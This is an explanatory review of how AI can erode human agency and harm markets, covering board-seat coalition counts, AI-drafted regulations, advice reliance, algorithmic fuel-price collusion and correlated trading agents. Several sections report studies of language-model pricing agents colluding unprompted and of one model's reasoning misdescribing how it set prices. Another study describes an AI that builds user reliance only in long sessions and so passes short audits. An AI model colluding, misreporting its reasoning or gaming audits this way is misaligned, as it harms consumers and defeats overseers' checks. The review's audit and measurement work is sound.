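*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that spend so much on visible crises that they lose the expertise to question AI. In the simulation, people keep their votes and formal authority, but their ability to regain control disappears within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These estimates follow from assumptions about a society that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them today. A measure based on how organisations make decisions now would be more useful.

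### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research institute RAND, based their measure on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the same theory to analyse how the public could control AI systems.

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. In a five-member committee with majority rule, any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures:

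- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups have the power to decide
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many humans and AIs they contain

They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. The simplest, which they call disenfranchisement, is to remove people from the decision. If two people leave the committee and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. Every coalition is still entirely human, so an analyst who looked only at composition would miss that the minimal size has fallen from three to two.

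Another route is to give AIs a say. The table shows what happens as AIs replace people on the committee one by one.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

*Minimal coalitions in a five-member committee with majority rule.*

With two AI members, the three people can still pass anything, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the two people need an AI's support to pass anything, while the AIs can pass measures on their own. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would allow two AIs on this committee but not three.

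The apparent speed of the loss depends on which figure an analyst reports. Replacing the first person with an AI eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions, so most of the damage seems to happen at once. But the average number of people in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with each replacement, from 3 to 2.4 to 1.8 and so on. Reporting both figures would avoid misleading readers.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and they suggest monitoring how far an organisation is from it. This description fits some harmless cases, such as a committee that requires unanimity, where the only minimal coalition contains every member. It also fits a human dictator. To recognise a loss of human agency to AI, an analyst would also need to know who is in the remaining coalition.

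The mathematics also cannot show that the end state would be permanent. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives practical reasons why it might be. AIs in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be expensive. Organisations can check their own skills with withdrawal tests like those for doctors, while they still have the authority to switch the AI off.

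### When an AI chooses the options

The third route is agenda control, in which an AI influences which options people see. Suppose a city has 100 proposals for a vacant site. An AI cuts the list to three, and a committee of five people votes on those. The vote still has ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human, just as it would without the AI.

But the AI may have made most of the decision. Suppose all five people would rank the 100 proposals in the same order, and the AI favours the one they would rank 40th. If it lists that proposal with two they would rank lower, they will unanimously choose the AI's favourite, even though they would have preferred 39 of the proposals they never saw.

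An analyst could try to fix the count by treating the shortlist as part of the decision. A proposal then needs the AI to list it and three people to vote for it, so each of the ten minimal coalitions consists of the AI and three people, and none is entirely human. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) takes a broader approach that would also show the AI's role. It represents people and AIs as a network, with arrows showing whose output influences whom, so an AI that drew up the shortlist would have an arrow to every voter.

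Both methods show that the AI has influence, but not how it uses that influence. They would give the same result for an AI that reliably picked the committee's three favourites. To tell the difference, someone has to compare the committee's choice with the one it would have made from a fuller list.

The city could do this with spot checks. In some decisions, staff could add three randomly chosen rejected proposals to the shortlist without telling the committee which they were. If the AI's favourite ranks 40th, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the additions is better, in which case the committee will vote for it. If the favourite ranks fifth, the chance is only 12%. A few checks would expose a severe distortion, but a mild one could persist for a long time.

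Spot checks require a list of rejected options, which may not exist if the AI also generates the proposals. In that case, people could write down some of their own ideas before they see the AI's. This takes time, but it would show whether the AI regularly omits options they want.

### An AI with a seat on the board

The count can be applied to a real board. In September 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI called SKAI a board seat and a vote. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) says that SKAI analyses regulations, board decisions since 2008 and other records to help the board make better-informed decisions. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial matters.

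Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* gives the dates needed to count the coalitions before and after SKAI joined. One of the seven human members left on 25 September, and SKAI joined the next day. Another person joined on 20 December, bringing the board to eight.

| Board | Minimal coalitions | All human | Share all human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 35 | 35 | 100% |
| Six people and SKAI | 35 | 15 | 43% |
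| Seven people and SKAI | 56 | 21 | 38% |

*Assumes that each member has one vote and that a majority of the whole board decides.*

Adding a person reduced the share of all-human coalitions because a board of eight needs five votes where a board of seven needs four, and five are harder to find without SKAI. If the chairman could break ties, the share would have risen to 46%. A small detail of the voting rules can reverse the apparent trend, so anyone comparing organisations or years should state the rules they assumed.

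The table probably exaggerates SKAI's power. On the eight-member board, its vote would change the result only when the people split four to three. The government is also the fund's sole shareholder. It elects the board and approves the fund's strategy, and the prime minister chairs the board. The board considered 79 matters at 21 meetings in 2025, but the fund's summary does not include SKAI's votes. A record of how often SKAI's vote settled the matter would be more informative than the number of coalitions. (The board may have changed since, because the fund got a new head in December 2026, as Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports.)

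Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told the news agency Fergana that SKAI has only one vote and that people write its instructions, which the public will never see. IT specialists told the agency that the appointment was a publicity stunt, though one thought a well-trained system could be useful.

If Polovinko is right about the instructions, SKAI might increase a person's power more than an AI's. If one of the six people on the seven-member board controlled SKAI's vote, that person would effectively have two votes and would belong to 10 of the 15 minimal coalitions, while each of the other five people would belong to 8. There is no evidence that anyone controls SKAI's vote in this way, but an analyst who counted SKAI simply as an AI would miss such control.

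Other measures of human agency have the same gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sketches a scale on which 0 means people have no meaningful influence and 1 means they have a great deal. It acknowledges that the scale does not specify how that influence is divided among people. A society in which one person commanded every AI might score well even though almost everyone had lost their influence.

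SKAI may also influence decisions more through its analysis than through its vote. If all seven people read its summary before a meeting, the summary could sway several votes at once. The coalition count includes only SKAI's own vote, so it doesn't measure this influence.

### Who decides when a person signs what an AI drafted?

Far more organisations use AI to write documents than to cast votes. The US Department of Transportation, which regulates road and air safety, plans to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini. According to ProPublica, the department wants to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, instead of months or years. Ascher (2026) reports that officials think AI could do 80% to 90% of the work, and that the department's general counsel said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

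If one official has to approve each draft, the only minimal coalition consists of that official alone. This is true whether a team of lawyers wrote the draft over a year or Gemini wrote it in a morning, so formally no human agency has been lost. The law blog Notice & Comment raises the concern that, in the extreme case, an AI could choose what to regulate, write the rule, justify it and answer the public's objections, with people rubber-stamping the result.

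It seems reasonable to say that a person decides to the extent that they could have changed the result and had a realistic chance to form their own view of it. The official meets the first condition because they can refuse to sign. Whether they meet the second depends on how much time they have, how well they know the subject and whether they can see any alternatives.

To track some of this, Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Time and scope are fairly easy to record, but the override rate is ambiguous. An official who approves 98 of 100 drafts unchanged may have received 98 good drafts or may have stopped reading them. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making.

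A department could find out by planting known mistakes in some of the drafts and removing them before publication. If the official catches 18 of 20 mistakes, their signature means that someone has checked the text, but if they catch only 3, it means very little. Hospitals and airports could test other kinds of approval the same way, though never with a mistake that could reach a patient or passenger.

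An official who finds every mistake in Gemini's draft may still not have made the important choices. Whoever writes a rule on lorry brakes has to decide which lorries it covers, how strict it is and when it takes effect. Someone checking a finished draft may never ask whether the rule should cover buses too. The official could write down a preferred answer to each question before opening the draft. If the final rules nearly always follow the draft where it differs from those answers, Gemini is making most of the choices. The official might have had good reasons to change their mind, so someone would need to read a sample of the cases. Boudreaux similarly sets out his ideas in his own work before he asks a model anything.

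### More AI can also mean more agency

Kulveit and colleagues propose simpler measures of lost influence, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular culture that people create. These figures would be useful, but they don't distinguish uses of AI that weaken people from uses that strengthen them. A tenants' group that drafts all its letters with AI may rely on it heavily and also be winning arguments with its landlord for the first time. Boudreaux says his agency has grown in some ways, because he can now build apps. Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among the questions researchers still have to answer.

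Coalition counts have the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. If a housing committee gave such a delegate a seat on behalf of residents who work nights, the committee would lose most of its all-human coalitions, but its decisions might move closer to what the residents wanted.

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) offers an index that can, at least in theory, distinguish good influence from bad. It covers one person and one AI that can only give advice. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and after a year can no longer work out the route alone.

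In the model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each round:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, a person who starts by ignoring the advice will follow it about 60% of the time after ten rounds, and eventually about 83%.

The index compares two outcomes, both judged by what the person originally wanted:

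disempowerment = what they could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the AI's influence.

Suppose that without help, the driver could score 70 out of 100 for good journeys. If the assistant raises the score to 80, the index is −10, which means the driver has gained. If it sends the driver past shops that pay for the traffic and the score falls to 60, the index is 10. Reliance might be equally high in both cases, so measuring how often people use the assistant would not distinguish them.

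Oberman separately defines a person's power as the outcome they could guarantee even if the advice became harmful. Under the model's assumptions, this power cannot rise as reliance grows, however good the advice has been. The driver with the helpful assistant may therefore be better off but less secure, like the prosperous citizens in Kulveit and colleagues' account of relative disempowerment.

Moon and Boudreaux's measures are much easier to apply than Oberman's index, because they require only the membership and the rules. The index requires knowing what a person wants and how well they would have done alone. It also always compares them with their original unaided ability, even though that ability fades with disuse. The model leaves out advice that changes what people want. It also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, which may be one of the most empowering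 ways to use an AI. For example, a driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead.

The model nonetheless suggests that agency audits should include long sessions. Building reliance lowers the AI's reward at first and raises it later, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI rewarded for approval does best if it never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does so in 16-round sessions. An auditor who tested that AI only in short sessions would find nothing wrong, even if its users talked to it for months.

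## Pricing software at German petrol stations: finding a harm with no complaint

When a petrol station lets software set its prices, people outside the company usually can't tell. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used public price records to work out which German stations had probably started using such software around 2017. Profit margins rose at the stations with local rivals but not at those without. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

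This looks like algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. The evidence that competition weakened is fairly good, but it is less clear how much prices rose or whether the programs learned to raise them.

### Inferring the software from the prices

German stations must report every price change to a public office within a minute. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also gave researchers a record of how each station sets its prices. The 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method and covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

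Software vendors advertised that their programs reacted rapidly and continuously to the market. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for structural breaks in how often a station changed its price each week, by how much, and how soon it responded to a rival's change. For each of these three measures, they tested every week as a possible break by comparing the station's behavior before and after it. They took the week with the strongest evidence of a change as the candidate break.

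A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only if it had significant breaks in at least two measures within four weeks of each other. This gave them 3,323 adopters, about 21% of stations. Among all stations with a break in the relevant measure, the average number of price changes rose from six to nine a day, and the average response time fell from 64 to 54 minutes.

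In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the version the journal accepted. The accepted version uses four measures, including how strongly prices respond to the weather and to the cost of crude oil, and finds that about 20% of stations adopted pricing software.

Some of these labels are probably false alarms, because the method picks a best week even for a station where nothing happened. If a station's three candidate breaks fell at random among 110 weeks, there would be a 23% chance that at least two were within four weeks of each other. That is about the share of stations the researchers labelled as adopters. The real rate of false matches should be lower, because the breaks also had to be statistically significant. The dates are more reassuring, because more than half of the adopters' breaks fell in the spring or summer of 2017, when trade publications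 reported that the software was becoming available. Random dates would put only about a quarter there.

The researchers had no customer list to check their labels against. They chose their measures partly from the marketing of a Danish vendor, a2i Systems, which later told them it had never been active in Germany. But a German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that a2i's software was available there, and Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted it. Another vendor, Kalibrate, had contracts with two German brands.

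### Allowing for the fact that stations choose

Adopters were more likely to be in dense areas with many competitors, and they may also have had better managers, so the software might not be the reason for any change in their margins. A simple comparison found almost no effect on margins.

To get around this problem, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. This share is an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. A brand's head office can train stations and help pay for new equipment, and it is unlikely to do so because of conditions at one station.

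In a simplified example, half of brand A's stations adopt the software and a tenth of brand B's do, and average margins rise by 0.4 cents more at A. If adoption explains the difference, 40 percentage points of adoption raise the average margin by 0.4 cents, so each adopting station gains 1 cent.

In the same example, if the break test misses half of the adopters at both brands, the gap in measured adoption shrinks to 20 points and the estimated gain doubles to 2 cents. With this kind of instrument, random labelling errors are more likely to exaggerate an effect than to understate it, although they would not create one where none exists. Assad and colleagues nonetheless call their estimates lower bounds because the test probably misses some adopters.

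### What happened to margins

The margin here is the price per litre minus taxes and the regional wholesale price. It averaged 8.3 cents.

| | Change in margin after adoption, cents per litre | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters with no rival in the postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with a rival in the postcode | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station markets, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
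| Two-station markets, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

*Figures from the 2020 version. The intervals are calculated from its rounded standard errors.*

Software can raise profits without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand better. But such gains should also appear at a station with no rivals and at one whose rival still sets prices by hand. The researchers found no significant gain in either case, which is the main reason to suspect that the programs affect competition.

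The comparison with isolated stations is not decisive, because the confidence interval for those stations includes the 0.9 cents that the other stations gained. The result for two-station markets is stronger, but both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 such markets.

The headline figures have also changed between versions. The average gain for adopters was 9% in 2020 and about 15% in the version that Clark and Ershov summarise. For small markets where every station adopted, the gain was 38% in 2020 and almost 40% in 2023. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for these markets, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still cites 28%, from an early draft. All of these figures show a gain, but the small-market one is best treated as "roughly a third".

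### The year before margins rose

In markets where both stations adopted the software, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is significant at the 5% level. Assad and colleagues argue that programs that were bad at competing would have raised margins at once, so the delay suggests that they gradually learned not to undercut each other.

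The programs' behaviour fits this account. After both stations adopted the software, each became 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match a rise. The station that was usually more expensive also stopped undercutting the cheaper one, which it had previously done on about one day in ten.

A price cut can be unprofitable if a rival matches it quickly. Suppose a station sells 100 litres an hour at a margin of 11 cents a litre, earning €11 an hour. If it cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts another 50 litres an hour, it earns €13.50 an hour until its rival matches the cut. Suppose both stations then sell 100 litres at a margin of 9 cents, earning €9 each, for one hour before prices recover. If the rival takes 64 minutes to respond, the station that cut its price gains €2.67 and then loses €2, so the cut was worthwhile. If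 the rival takes five minutes, the station gains 21 cents and then loses €2. Each station's pricing program can learn this from its own sales, without exchanging messages with the other.

The delay has other possible explanations. Only markets that adopted early had a full year of later data, so the 3.9 cents may partly reflect how those markets differed from the rest. It may also have been the station owners, who could change the software's goals, who learned, rather than the software.

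Computer simulations offer mixed support. In work by Calvano and colleagues that Assad and colleagues cite, simple learning programs reached high prices on their own, but only after a very long time. Assad and colleagues equate about 500,000 simulated steps with at least a year, assuming each step lasts a few minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that the simulations needed about a million steps and that German stations changed their prices about once an hour, so learning would take 114 years. Vendors could shorten this by training programs on past data or using better learning methods, but they have not published enough about their software for anyone to check whether they do.

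### Why nobody reported it

A driver who covers 12,000 kilometres a year at 6 litres per 100 kilometres buys 720 litres of fuel. In two-station markets where both stations adopted the pricing software, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, which would cost this driver an extra €2 per 50-litre tank, or €29 a year. At a typical adopter with local rivals, prices rose by 0.7 cents a litre, which would cost the driver an extra €5 a year.

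Drivers would struggle to notice either amount. *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (Siemroth, 2026) cites motoring-club figures showing that the average German petrol price varied by 12.5 cents within a day in 2025. A driver who filled up at the wrong hour lost three times as much as one who used a station with colluding software.

The national cost depends on how many stations adopt the software. Suppose Germans buy 20 billion litres of petrol a year and every station sells the same amount. If a fifth of stations raise prices by 0.7 cents a litre, drivers pay an extra €28 million a year. If every station adopts the software and prices rise by 4 cents a litre at all but the 13% of stations with no rival in their postcode, drivers pay about €700 million extra. The second figure is speculative because it assumes that markets with many stations would behave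 like those with two.

An incident database would have little to record in either case. The software works, the companies may not be breaking the law, and no driver's receipt shows what the price would otherwise have been. Even a suspicious station owner would find only that the software was raising profits, as the vendor had promised.

### Could something else explain it?

The instrument fails if a brand changed its pricing strategy for some other reason at the same time. If a head office had told its stations to change prices more often and avoid price wars, the researchers would have seen breaks across the brand and higher margins where its stations had rivals, even with no AI involved. They reran the analysis without Aral, the large brand that seemed to adopt earliest, and separately without markets containing Shell stations, because Shell had introduced a price-matching guarantee in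 2015. The results held both times. The software needs a good connection, so they also tried the quality of local broadband as the instrument and got similar results. When they used the adoption rate of an unrelated brand instead, the effect disappeared, as expected.

Another possibility is that rival stations bought the same product and the vendor's program coordinated their prices. Drivers would pay the same either way, but a regulator would need to know, because a shared vendor is easier to investigate than two programs that learned separately. Assad and colleagues could not tell which had happened, and recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software.

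*Algorithmic collusion*, a 2021 review of the field, rated an early version of the study as "weak positive" evidence. That seems slightly harsh for the current version, given how many checks it passed. Still, the study covers only one product in one country, and its authors say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved.

### Language models as price setters

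The programs in the early simulations needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. Language models can set prices from written instructions straight away. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude.

Real markets may be less favourable to collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested agents based on the DeepSeek-R1 model and found that high prices were harder to sustain when the agents differed in patience or in what they knew about past prices. An impatient agent gives more weight to today's extra sales than to tomorrow's price war, so it is more likely to undercut its rivals. Competing companies usually differ in these ways, unless they all buy the same agent with the same default settings.

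People can also keep algorithms from holding prices up. In an experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could let an algorithm set their prices. Prices were higher at first but fell in later rounds as participants overrode or undercut the algorithm, and fewer of them used it over time. Petrol stations may be different, since one vendor says 80% to 90% of owners don't change its default settings.

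Auditors looking for collusion by language models need to check the prices as well as the models' written reasoning. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in simulated markets of two and three sellers. The most collusive model's reasoning openly stated an intention to cooperate but misdescribed how the model arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning described this most accurately still charged more than the competitive price. An auditor who read only the reasoning could therefore find an honest account and miss the harm.

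### Screening a market

Regulators could repeat the German study while software is spreading, instead of years later. In the first six months, stations in two-adopter markets were already 6 percentage points more likely to match price cuts within five minutes, before margins had clearly risen. Fast matching might be a useful weak signal, but it would raise many false alarms because fierce competitors also match price cuts quickly. The evidence is also partly circular, since the study used faster responses as one of the signs to identify adopters. The stations did not match price rises any faster, and that difference is more telling than the speed alone.

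If a regulator knows who uses which software, it can run a more direct test. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) applies such a test to large batteries that sell electricity through automated bidding programs. It estimates how much weight a battery's bids give to the profits of other owners who use the same provider, where 0 means none. For the two dominant providers, Tesla and Fluence, the estimate was at least 0.75 when the provider had roughly 30% to 70% of the batteries whose bids were close to setting the price. Below 30%, the paper found no sign that bids gave weight to other owners' profits.

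If other markets have a similar threshold, regulators could use a provider's market share as a warning before prices rise. The share at which petrol software becomes a problem could be quite different, so regulators would have to estimate it separately.

Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs before companies use them, by simulating a rival's price cut and flagging any program that punishes the cut. The test would catch a rule written into the code, but it could miss a strategy the program learns only after a year of competing with a particular rival.

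### What the law can reach

In most countries, competition law forbids companies to agree on prices but allows each to respond to what the others charge. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would usually break no law, even if the result is the same as a cartel's.

Recent American lawsuits, whose claims are still unproven, avoid this obstacle by focusing on shared software or data. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* describes the claim, filed in June 2026, that Californian fuel retailers gave Kalibrate confidential data and control over their pricing. Walmart is also a defendant, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). In October, Claims Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* (2026) reported a similar case about menu prices.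 Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* describes a November suit accusing major US airlines of sharing pricing information through a common data hub.

According to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, California has amended its antitrust law to make clear that coordinating prices through an algorithm is as illegal as doing so in person, and the European Commission has confidential investigations under way. When competitors use the same vendor, lawyers can examine a contract and a flow of data, but they would have neither if two stations' separate programs had learned to match each other's price cuts.

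Germany has instead regulated fuel prices directly. A provision described in Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2026) targets "unreasonable" fuel prices charged by companies with market power. It does not depend on finding an agreement, so in principle it could cover programs that learned separately. But in the study, a 4-cent rise was only about 3% of the pump price, which would be hard to call unreasonable. Andreas Mundt, the head of the German cartel office, told the broadcaster n-tv in June 2026 that his office could not lower prices at the push of a button.

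Germany also now lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, although they can cut them at any time. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, on the government's first review, reports that stations now change prices only six or seven times a day and that petrol has probably not become cheaper. By September, n-tv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) was reporting a debate in the upper house of parliament about ending the rule. Comparing prices before and after the rule is a poor test of its effect, because the war in Iran pushed up oil prices in the same month that the government proposed it.

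The rule might even help software sustain high prices, since a station that cuts its price and gets no extra customers can't raise it again until the next noon. The rule also spoils the method that Assad and colleagues used. When it began, every station changed how often it adjusts its prices, so a search for structural breaks would now label many of them as adopters. A public register of which stations use which software would solve that problem and cost little, because the vendors already know who their customers are.

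## Financial agents that act alike: measuring shared risk before a crash

Investment programs can do harm by reacting to the same event in the same way. In October 1987, American funds were using a technique called portfolio insurance to manage $60–90 billion of shares by formula. The formula told them to sell shares as prices fell, which would have limited the losses of any one fund. But many funds sold at once, which pushed prices down and triggered more selling.

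Kohli (2026) warns in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that something similar could happen with household savings if they are managed by AI agents, which can trade without a person approving each step. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. A few companies supply most of the models behind such tools.

*Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows mathematically that every agent can pass its own audit while the market becomes extremely fragile because the agents' strategies respond to the same factors.

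### How shared errors add up

Suppose 1,000 agents estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically wrong by £10. If their errors are unrelated, most of the error cancels out, and the average estimate is typically wrong by about 32p. If the errors of each pair of agents have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about £5.50.

These figures come from the variance of an average. Variance is the square of the typical error, which we can call σ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a term for each pair of agents, counted in both directions. With N agents and an average correlation of ρ, this gives

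variance of the sum = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the part in brackets is 0.3007, and its square root is 0.55. Together, these agents are about as accurate as 3.3 independent ones. Adding more agents shrinks only the second term, leaving ρ unchanged, so a million agents would be hardly more accurate than a thousand.

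| Correlation | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 55% |

*Typical error of the average, as a share of one agent's typical error.*

Even a correlation of 0.01 between agents triples the combined error of 1,000 agents. Someone comparing two of them would have almost no chance of noticing the correlation.

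### Estimating correlation from totals

Comparing 1,000 agents directly would mean checking 499,500 pairs and seeing every client's trades. Kohli shows that daily totals are enough. Each agent's net purchases are first put on a common scale, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. If S is the sum for one day, the formula above becomes

average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ,

so

ρ = (average of S² − N) / [N(N − 1)].

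If 1,000 agents trade independently, S² averages 1,000, and a typical daily total is about 32 above or below zero. If S² averages 300,700 instead, the average correlation between pairs of agents is 299,700 / 999,000, or 0.3. With 250 days of data, the estimated number of independent agents would have a standard error of about 9%, if each day's trading does not depend on the previous day's.

A high correlation between agents' trades can be harmless. For example, if a company admits to fraud, sensible agents will all sell its shares. When agents move together, someone still has to find out whether they had a good reason.

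### Do real models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

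Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two strangers would probably also agree more than a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the employers could have been right to reject them.

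There is less evidence from trading, and it is newer. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value. What remained had a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging over even a very large group would leave roughly half the variance of a single model. More capable models resembled one another more, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

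Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the reported statistics overstate how certain the link with capability is. The remainder also includes what may be reasonable responses to price trends and analysts' opinions.

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for a single share. With accurate information, the models kept the price closer to its true value than traders who bought and sold at random. In another test, every model read commentary claiming that the fair value was 25–30% too high, with instructions to trade on a lower figure. When models did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

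This was partly a test of whether models obey bad instructions, and a real agent would probably see some commentary that disagreed. But the models were similar in both results, so a supervisor can't judge from correlation alone whether agents make a market safer.

### A simulated market of wealth agents

Kohli's model covers many clients and 20 large American companies. Each client has an agent that assesses the companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes too volatile. Three in ten halve their holdings if the client has lost more than 15% from the peak. Clients are more likely to consult their agents after a large price move. The agents' combined orders change prices, which can lead to more selling.

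The agents follow fixed rules, and no language model is involved. All the results below come from simulation, though Kohli based several inputs on real data.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share returns | 8,312 days, 1990–2022 | Real returns, resampled in blocks |
| Providers' shares of clients | 80.5%, 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0% | Chatbot use in September 2026 |
| Correlation between providers' models | 0.48 | Ross and colleagues |
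| Part of an agent's view specific to its client | 40% | Assumed |
| Share of the market that agents manage | 5%, varied from 1% to 15% | Scenario |

The first result is a lower limit on shared risk. The chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider is 0.66, which is the sum of the squared provider shares. Clients with the same provider share all of the view that isn't personal to them, and clients with different providers share 48% of it. The average correlation between two agents' views is therefore

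0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49.

The number of independent decision-makers is 1 / 0.49, or about two, however many clients there are. Splitting the clients equally among a very large number of providers would raise it only to 3.5.

The assumed 40% matters more than any of the measured inputs. Elsewhere Kohli tries values from 20% to 90%, which give between 1.5 and 12 independent decision-makers. A bank could measure the true figure fairly easily by giving its agent the same news on behalf of a thousand different clients and comparing the advice.

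Kohli then measured how far the agents pushed the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded immediately caused a fall about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as a traditional automated adviser with the same views and a monthly review. When agents managed 5% of the market, the margin of error was almost as large as this difference.

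Kohli replayed real share returns from past crises with agents added. Agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the 40% fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. They would have made the 2008 fall 1.5 percentage points smaller, because they sold early in a long decline and bought again before the bottom. In the model, the agents are therefore dangerous mainly in fast crashes.

### What model concentration changes

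In the simulation, market-wide selling was no lower when clients were spread among more companies than when one company's model advised 80% of them.

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different risk rules for different agents | −52% (±6) |
| The last two, plus a limit on agents' daily trading | −63% (±4) |

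An agent usually sells one company's shares to buy another's, so shared views mostly move money between shares and cause crowding in particular companies. Market-wide selling comes from the risk rules, which make many agents cut their holdings of every share on the same day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues that the risk from a shared model can only be prevented or cut off at its source. In Kohli's model, varying the rules around the shared model worked well.

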